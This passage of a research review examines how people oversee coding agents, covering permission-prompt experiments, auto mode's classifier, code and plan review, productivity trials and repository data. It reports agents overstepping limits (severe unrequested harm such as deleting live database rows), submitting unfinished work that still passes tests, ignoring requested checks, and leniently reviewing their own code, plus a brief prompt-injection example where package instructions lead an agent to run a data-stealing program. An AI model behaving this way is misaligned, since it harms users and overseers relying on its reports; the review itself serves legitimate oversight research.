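Agents also do unnecessary work. METR had to delete leftover debugging files from agents' changes before the maintainers saw them. The handwritten option loop in SlopCodeBench used far more code than the library call it replaced.

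Newer models may repeat themselves less. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 averaged 3.8 rounds of editing on the company's coding benchmark, compared with 6.0 for Opus 4.8, and made about 10% fewer tool calls. The count doesn't separate needless edits from useful corrections, but Fable 5 also scored higher, so it didn't do less work simply by giving up sooner.

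When agents succeed, working on their own earlier code seems to add little effort. Among the 325 tasks in SWE-Maintain where an agent passed all the tests starting from both its own code and the developers', it typically used about 3% more tokens on its own code, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenHands was the only system with a clear increase, at 19%.

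## Experiments with people who approve, review and use agents

Other researchers have tested how well people supervise agents, which none of those benchmarks measured. They show participants a series of requests or code changes, including some bad ones, and count how many of the bad ones participants accept.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments before it made auto mode the default in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers answered the agent's permission prompts in a test environment, knowing it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

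The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Both blocked 137 commands, the classifier alone blocked 800, the tester alone blocked 6, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

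If the harness had stopped every command that either the classifier or a tester blocked, it would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier caught alone. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to catch.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as their sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Researchers call this approval fatigue, meaning that people who answer many prompts stop reading them. But testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, which could explain part of the drop. The later commands were probably no harder to recognise, because the classifier's blocking rate did not fall.

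These rates change the earlier calculation of when a prompt is worthwhile. For the risky command in that example, a $2 prompt prevented $8 of damage on average if the developer caught 80% of harmful requests. If the developer catches only 13.6%, the same prompt prevents $1.36 of damage, and at 5% it prevents 50 cents, so in both cases it costs more than it saves.

### Whether the result applies to real developers

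The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects, because they might reasonably assume that a destructive command in a test environment can't hurt anybody. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Real stakes would have to raise the human rate more than sixfold for it to match the classifier's.

The choice of commands probably favoured the classifier. Its usual mistake is wrongly treating a command as authorised by the user, which is less likely when the command is plainly dangerous and nobody asked for it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, used deliberately ambiguous cases, in which the user's intent was clear but the permitted scope was not. It found a miss rate well above the 17% Anthropic reported, largely because auto mode doesn't check some file edits.

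Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead, and its report doesn't give the share of harmless commands that the testers refused. Willison still accepts the main conclusion, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make agents safe. But Willison notes that the classifier missed 11% of the commands, and wants more independent confirmation of a separate claim, that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. In Willison's example, instructions in a software package direct the agent to fetch some files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals data. Willison would rather deny agents access to anything they could use to do harm.

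Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes production changes, but its experiment gives little reason to think an ordinary permission prompt would be enough.

### Prompts that people can judge

The lack of real stakes can't fully explain the 13.6%, because people in other simulations caught far more. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

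One group had to approve or block every action. It blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. A second group saw only the ten actions that a model had flagged. These included all seven overreaching actions, of which the group blocked 53.9%. Seeing fewer prompts did not make people noticeably stricter, at least in a session this short.

A third group first set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. It blocked only about 40%. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Yan recruited extra people for this group later, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

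Some of the approvals may have been sensible. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might not mind. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Coding agents often show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

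*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the contents of an approval prompt matter. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv and asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

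| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Stating the consequence did not help when the violation depended on a link across several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of those unsafe requests with either prompt.

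Participants took about 17 seconds longer with the prompt that stated the consequence than with the short description, which costs 42 cents if a reviewer's time is worth $90 an hour. They stopped a further 31% of unsafe requests with it. The extra time is worthwhile when a request's expected loss is above about $1.40, ignoring the small rise in wrongly refused requests. But participants found this prompt much more demanding (43 on a standard workload scale, compared with 27), so they might tire of it sooner over a full working day.

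Even a well-designed prompt would probably do worse in ordinary use, because people have less reason to keep checking when unsafe requests are rare. Half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, as were 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

### Reviewing finished code

Developers who review code carefully don't always review an agent's actions as carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reading the code later can't replace reviewing the actions, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

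In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants were asked to accept or reject a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex. Since agents' code in SlopCodeBench grew more complex from one stage to the next, reviewers may accept more wrong revisions as a long project goes on.

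Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no detectable effect. However, in a survey of 239 practitioners in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones. The experiment tested small revisions that a reviewer could accept with one click, so reviewers may be stricter with whole pull requests, or they may overestimate how strict they are.

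An AI reviewer can direct people's attention without improving what they find. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) had 29 professional developers review programs with or without an automatic review to start from. Those given one kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the code it flagged, but they did not find a larger number of severe faults. The models behind such tools have improved a great deal since.

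Explanations have a similar problem. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that explanations placed beside the relevant lines raised people's trust in an AI reviewer. More trust helps only if people can still tell when the AI is wrong. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied people who checked the recorded steps of a web-browsing agent. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, a display that helped people find errors faster also gave them more false confidence.

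AI help can also give reviewers more to check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials in which a model turned reviewers' comments into suggested patches during live code review. Reviews took 3% longer in the first trial, which could be due to chance (p = 0.095), and longer still when more patches appeared. Reviewers felt responsible for checking the patches as well as the original code. In a second trial, the tool collapsed the patches for reviewers and showed them in full only to the code's author. Reviews in that trial took no longer than usual.

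People and AI reviewers catch different bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on past code changes whose bugs people had since confirmed. The best one, which used Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs people had caught before the change was merged and 64.2% of those people found only after the merge. It was weaker on large, mixed changes and on bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of the code.

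The AI reviewer's catches overlapped less with people's than the action classifier's did in Anthropic's experiment. The reviewer missed 20% of the bugs that people had caught before merging, whereas the classifier missed only 4% of the commands that people blocked. A team that dropped human code review would therefore lose much more than one that dropped permission prompts. A team would also gain from adding an AI reviewer, which found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that people had missed. These percentages don't account for false alarms, which people would have to read and dismiss.

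Fatigue may affect code review too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. In the same projects, approval of human-written changes declined. The shift was associated with each reviewer's experience rather than the date, so improvements in the agents are unlikely to explain all of it. But the study was observational, and some reviewers may have correctly learned which changes needed less attention.

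### Reviewing plans before the work starts

A plan is usually shorter than the finished change, and it takes less work to correct because the agent hasn't written any code yet. But developers often read plans quickly. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting their time on them or approving them without much review. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to check the result.

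Some faults are impossible to see in a plan. One interviewee described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network did not allow. The only record of this restriction was deep in another team's documentation.

Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, which presents a plan as a structured document, marks the agent's assumptions and lets the developer comment on individual parts. Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan in Waypoint and one in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Reviewing and revising took an average of 18.0 minutes in Waypoint and 8.2 minutes in plan mode. The developers asked for tests or other evidence 20 times in Waypoint and 6 times in plan mode, and they corrected or added required behaviour 15 times in Waypoint and 7 times in plan mode.

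Agents then carried out all 32 plans without supervision. They followed 31 of the 33 requests that developers had added in Waypoint and 11 of the 18 added in plan mode. Most of the ignored requests concerned tests or final checks. Every result passed the tests for the task, including one where the agent stopped after the server code and left out the planned web and mobile changes. A developer who relied on those tests would have accepted the unfinished work, but could have found the gap by comparing the result with the plan.

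The longer review with Waypoint did not measurably improve developers' scores on a quiz testing their understanding of the project and the plan, but they were more willing to let the agent proceed afterward. They never inspected the finished code, so the study can't show whether reviewing a plan catches more faults than reviewing the result. In real use, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, according to Anthropic.

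### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Reviewers need to understand the code, and writing it is one way to understand it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. They randomly gave each student either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples, so the student had to write or adapt the code.

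Students who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about what their own code contained and did, which is a large gap for a study of this kind. Every student then had to add features with only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, but only because they started from more complete code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

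Students who accepted edits automatically or pasted the task description as a prompt tended to understand less. Students chose these habits themselves, so the less interested ones may have been more likely to adopt them. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. A better model would probably widen the difference in finished work, but there is little reason to think it would make people read more of the code.

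### Whether AI saves developers time

An agent saves time only if instructing it and checking its work take less time than doing the work by hand. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 to measure how AI affects the time developers need. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

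The 19% figure describes tools that are now long out of date. O'Reilly stresses a more lasting finding, that the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. This shows that people who supervise an AI tool can be wrong about whether it helps them.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these estimates of time saved unreliable and probably too low.

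The trial's main problem was losing the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose AI cuts the time for four-fifths of a developer's tasks by 5% and for the remaining fifth by 90%. The average saving per task is 22%, but if the developer keeps the 90% tasks out of the trial, it measures only 5%. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

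*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, starts from an overall saving of about 6% and finds about 12% on tasks that developers expected AI to help with most. Adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, with assumptions that deliberately favour AI, raises the estimate to about 20%. METR plans shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, and experiments with fixed tasks.

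Self-reported gains are much larger than measured ones. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. Value is not the same as speed, but the first estimate covers a period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. METR doubts that the gains are as large as reported. Its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates.

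### Extending code written with AI help

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether the time saved by writing code with an AI assistant is lost when another developer later extends that code. The experiment had two phases and 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants were each randomly given one of these versions to extend without AI.

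The second group took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the first developer had used AI. Any benefit or harm to maintenance was too small for the experiment to detect. In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI, though that comparison was not randomised.

This result is more favourable than those of CodeThread and SWE-Maintain, where agents did worse when they built on agent-written code. Supervision may be the most important difference. Borg and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2024, when developers mostly used assistants to complete lines or answer questions and still directed the work themselves. Their experiment also had people extend the code, while the other two studies used agents. It involved a single small application, so it could not detect harm that builds up over many changes. The experiment is good evidence that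 AI help need not make code harder to maintain, but it does not cover code that an agent wrote alone.

### Which tasks people oversee well

People oversee agents best when they make a few decisions and can see the consequences of each. Many will refuse an unwanted purchase or a public post, and developers add useful requirements and tests to a plan. In code review, people still catch bugs that a strong AI reviewer misses. They are bad at noticing one dangerous command among many routine ones, and at tracing a violation back through several steps. Complex code makes them more likely to approve mistakes, and they are unreliable judges of whether AI saves time.

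Routine commands are therefore better left to sandboxes and classifiers. People should spend their time on the plan, the finished change and the few irreversible actions. Approval requests for those actions should include the consequence as well as the command.

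## What usage records, repositories and surveys show

The people in those trials worked on tasks set by researchers. Evidence about ordinary work comes from agent vendors' session logs, public repositories, and developer surveys. These sources cover far more people over many months, but nobody randomly assigned those people to more or less supervision.

### How supervision changes with experience

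Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other agents that run on Anthropic's models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

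Anthropic interprets this as a change in how experienced users oversee the agent. Users who approve every action can redirect the agent at the next prompt and seldom need to interrupt it, while those who have turned the prompts off have to watch the work and step in. Experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests that they haven't simply stopped paying attention.

That reading is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction however they are supervised. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged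 about five a day. These heavy users may have supervised differently from the start.

An interruption can also come too late to stop a fast deletion, and the interruption rate doesn't reveal how many harmful actions people missed.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to request approval before an action, so its questions are mainly about the direction of the work. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moment.

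Anthropic could examine only individual tool calls from agents that other companies build on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when there was none. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A harness that asked for approval only on those calls would interrupt someone about once every 125 calls, so reserving people's attention for irreversible actions, as some advise, seems practical if the harness can recognise them.

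### Who makes which decisions

A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to about ten actions by the agent.

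Users with more expertise in the subject of a session got more work from each instruction. A novice's instruction led to about five actions, and an expert's to about twelve. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level and above. Verified success required both a favourable judgement by the model and firm evidence, such as passing tests or a commit. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

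This suggests that knowing the subject helps a person steer an agent, but the measure is partly circular. The model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one signal of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the reverse. A session that goes well may therefore make its user look more expert. Anthropic also could not observe whether anyone later used the code, and it left out automated sessions with no person present.

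### Approved commands and rejected plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, while Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 97% of permission prompts were approved. The high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous request and no others would approve 99.9%. The rate also doesn't show whether the refused 3% included the dangerous ones, so Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence on that point.

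The contrast with plans suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can discuss. But the two kinds of refusal are not equivalent, because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better draft, so part of the 39% consists of requests for revision.

Many users had also removed most of the approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules were broad, with 5% allowing any command and another 43% allowing an interpreter such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. For these users, manual approval had largely stopped limiting what the agent could do even before auto mode became the default.

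Anthropic also cites the payroll company Gusto as evidence that the classifier is useful. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a refusal by the classifier, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured earlier, 10% of sessions would have at least one false alarm if each sent about 26 harmless calls to the classifier.

### Severe harm in flagged sessions

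Anthropic then compared the two modes in real use. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety system had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The threshold for severe harm was deleting rows from a company's live database, or something equally serious. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

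These are shares of flagged sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which caused severe harm, and the safety system flagged all 63. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate would be 6.3%. If it flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because attempts that the classifier blocked also raised flags, the rate would be 2.4%. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the system flagged auto-mode sessions less readily. Anthropic's post gives neither the number of sessions in each mode nor the share flagged.

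Users had also chosen their own mode, because auto mode did not become the default until August. People who worked on live systems may have kept manual approval because their work was risky, which would raise the manual figure. Auto-mode users may have set longer tasks with more chances for harm, which would raise the auto-mode figure. The same problem affects Anthropic's report that auto-mode users at business customers ship about 25% more pull requests, because the most productive teams may have adopted auto mode first.

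The comparison points the same way as the experiment on dangerous commands, where all the testers faced the same kind of test. Together they make it likely that ordinary clicking through prompts is no safer than the classifier. The flagged sessions can't show how much safer the classifier is.

### Whether projects accept agents' pull requests

Usage logs cover only the session itself, so researchers use repositories to find out what happened to the work afterwards. On GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, an agent's pull request can often be identified by details such as a branch name beginning with "codex/". In *AIDev*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) used such details to collect 932,791 pull requests by five agents from 116,211 repositories.

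Many later studies use this collection, but it ends on 1 August 2025, so it describes agents far weaker than current ones. The traces also don't prove who wrote the code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, inspected 325 merged pull requests and found that the agent made all the substantive changes in 67%. A person and an agent both contributed to 22%, and a person wrote all the substantive code in 6%. The rest were unclear.

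Projects merge most agent pull requests, but at a lower rate than human ones. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed agent pull requests in popular projects, of which 6,774 (61%) were merged. Watanabe and colleagues found that 84% of 567 Claude Code pull requests were merged. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), that was below the rate for human pull requests from the same authors and projects. In *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, Lines reports a much wider gap among customers of LinearB, which sells software for measuring engineering teams.

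Pull requests can be rejected for reasons other than bad code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarises work by Ehsani and colleagues, who read rejected pull requests and found that most failed because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or builds or tests failed. Larger changes were less likely to be merged. Another study in the same summary found that projects closed most rejected agent pull requests without any comment on the code, so the agent's user often learned nothing about what to fix.

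Volume is part of the reason. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* describes a developer who submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, after submitting 176 of their own over three years. The reviewer in the earlier queueing example, who reviews ten a day, would need more than three working weeks to get through the 164.

### How much review they get

Studies disagree about how much faster agents' pull requests merge than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a negligible difference. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that agents' pull requests merged several times faster, with less discussion. The mix of agents studied may explain some of this disagreement. Codex's pull requests merge faster than other agents', possibly because people give it smaller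 and better-defined tasks.

A fast merge can mean that the change was easy to check or that nobody checked it. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues studied had received no human review. By early 2026, projects that had merged agents' work unchecked were starting to review it much as they review people's work, and the share had fallen close to the rate for pull requests written by people, about 14%.

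This seems to contradict *Habituation at the Gate*, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience with agents. Both trends could be real if more pull requests now get a human review but each review is lighter.

The independence of the reviews is also in doubt. For 40.1% of the agent pull requests, the only person who looked at them was the developer who had started the agent, whereas 21.5% of human pull requests had a comparably narrow review. Agents' work receives more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Agarwal and colleagues consider both definitions defensible. The developer did not write the code and can judge it afresh, but also chose the task and wants the result.

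Automated reviewers make human review even harder to count. A pull request with ten automated comments may look thoroughly discussed even if no person has read it. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in projects that use coding agents.

### How long agents' code lasts

Developers might have to rewrite agents' code soon after merging it if the code is poor. GitClear, an analytics company, raised this concern when it found that the share of lines reverted or updated within two weeks grew as AI assistants spread. Its data covers all lines changed from 2020 to 2023, so it can't separate AI-written code from the rest, and most coding agents came later.

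Rahman, Begoug and Shihab followed 648,959 lines of code from merged pull requests in 215 projects for at least five months. They compared agents' code with human code in the same project and gave every pull request equal weight. At any given time after the merge, agents' lines were 17% less likely to be changed than human lines (95% interval 7% to 25%).

When Rahman and colleagues counted every line equally, the difference between agents and people was no longer significant. Counting this way gives large pull requests more weight. Suppose one pull request adds 10,000 lines, which a developer reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. Then 91% of the lines have changed, all of them from a single pull request.

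The results also varied with the type of agent. When each pull request counts equally, developers later changed 24% of the lines from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, 35% of the lines written by humans, and 38% of the lines from Devin, a more autonomous agent. Human supervision may not explain the difference between the agents, because the labels "supervised" and "autonomous" describe how the companies offer their products, not how closely anyone supervised each task. The tasks may also have differed, and people had written more of the code in the supervised group.

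In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) then ran 88 versions of the analysis to test how much such results depend on the method. For the supervised agents, almost none found that developers changed the agents' code sooner than human code. For Devin, 15 of the 22 versions that compared code across projects did find this when every line was treated as independent evidence. But lines from one project often change together, and after a correction for this, only 3 of the 22 did, no more than chance would produce. Comparisons within projects found no difference.

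These projects therefore give little support to the fear that agents' code is disposable. But code can stay unchanged because it is good, because nobody uses it, or because nobody wants to touch it. In another study, Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed more bug fixes than human code, although it was changed about as often overall. Rahman and colleagues found that the difference in bug fixes depended on how the software classified the purpose of each change. Under every method they tried, people made most of the later changes to agents' code.

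### Projects before and after they adopt an agent

Individual lines of code reveal little about a whole project. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and projects that use it often store a settings file that shows when they began using it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matches 806 such projects with 1,380 others that had similar activity histories and the same main programming language.

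They used the difference-in-differences method. If, for example, a measure of complexity rises from 100 to 160 in projects that adopt the tool, and from 100 to 115 in similar projects that don't, the method assumes that the adopters would also have reached 115 without the tool. It attributes the rise from 115 to 160, or 39%, to the tool.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) repeated the analysis with agents that submit whole pull requests. It separated projects with no visible earlier use of an AI editor from those that already used one. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

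| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | +36% | +3%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6%* |
| Automatic warnings about the code | +30% | +18% | +19%* |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but this gain was gone after two months, while the added warnings and complexity remained. In the replication, projects that hadn't used an AI editor before were still adding more lines six months later. Projects that had used one gained little, perhaps because they had already benefited from AI or because review was slowing them down.

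Much of the increase in warnings came from having more code. In a second model, which accounted for each project's growth, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings and raised complexity by 9%. The agent's code may therefore have had about as many warnings per line as code written by people, but been somewhat harder to follow.

He and colleagues also propose that the extra complexity slowed later work. They report that new lines fall by 64.5% when complexity doubles, but their coefficient of −0.718 implies a fall of 39%, since 2^−0.718 is 0.61. A 42% rise in complexity would then reduce new lines by about 22%, which is too little to cancel the initial gain. They suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. The gain in speed persisted in months when developers were still editing the Cursor settings.

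The most consistent result is the increase in complexity, which appears in all three groups. The increase was stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor settings made most of the commits. But in projects that had an AI editor before adopting agents, complexity was already elevated two months before the first agent pull request, so something other than the agents may have contributed to it. The Cursor projects were also small, with a median of three contributors, and companies with stricter review might have kept complexity down. It is also uncertain how much the complexity matters, since untidy code barely predicted later failures in the benchmark studies.

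Written guidance for agents may reduce this loss of quality. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) found that code quality declined less after adopting agents in projects that kept such guidance in the repository. Teams that write guidance may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. The finding does not necessarily contradict the experiments in which instruction files did not help agents pass more tests, because those experiments did not measure warnings or complexity.

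### What developers report

The best-known survey of software teams comes from DORA, a research programme run by Google Cloud, which sells AI tools. Its most recent survey covered nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*). According to the summary in *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025), AI increased the amount of software that teams delivered but often reduced stability, meaning that more of their changes caused problems in use.

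Encore's *State of AI Native Delivery 2026* (2026), a report from a company that sells development tools, compares DORA's 2024 and 2025 results. In the 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% decrease in delivery and a 7.2% decrease in stability. In 2025, the effect on delivery had become positive, but the effect on stability was still negative.

Most newer surveys have a sponsor with something to sell. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Among the findings:

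- 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software.
- Half said that each developer now opens at least 25% more pull requests than before AI.
- 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human ones.
- 47% said that their organisation relies on coding agents to review code those agents wrote.
- 14% had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

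The 26% figure may be less bad than it sounds, because it excludes people who were only fairly confident. The 47% figure is more worrying for oversight because agents judge their own work leniently.

Two other vendors report similar pressures. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a report from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey for Undo, which sells debugging software. The survey found that the main bottleneck had moved to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Both companies sell products that address the problems their surveys found. However, in *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), DORA's Harvey, who does not sell a review tool, also names code review as a bottleneck.

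### Where the sources agree and conflict

Logs and surveys both indicate that people have moved from writing code to directing agents and checking their code. Repository data are consistent with this, since people still make most later changes to agents' code. Developers complain that review is a bottleneck, yet agents' pull requests merge at least as fast as people's. Both can be true, because an overloaded team may merge quickly by checking less.

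The Cursor study, its replication and DORA all found that adoption lowers quality. The line-survival studies found no sign of this, but they measure whether lines of code are later edited. A line can make a program harder to understand, or cause a failure through its interaction with other code, even if no one ever edits it.

Surveys differ most on time saved. In a survey by Atlassian, which sells software for managing development work, the share of developers who said that AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026). But DX, which sells developer analytics, reports in *AI in engineering* that developers save more time every quarter.

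The two companies may have surveyed different people or asked different questions. Developers may also change what they compare AI with as they get used to it. In Atlassian's survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. If those reports are accurate, some of the time developers save becomes work for someone else, and a survey of developers alone would miss that work.

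## Case reports of autonomous builds and of accidents

Case reports follow a single project or accident closely enough to record what people did and where the agents' work failed. Surveys and repository data cover thousands of projects but give little detail on any one of them.

### OpenAI's million-line product

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, all written by Codex, including tests, documentation and internal tools. The team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and the product had hundreds of users inside the company and some outside testers. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

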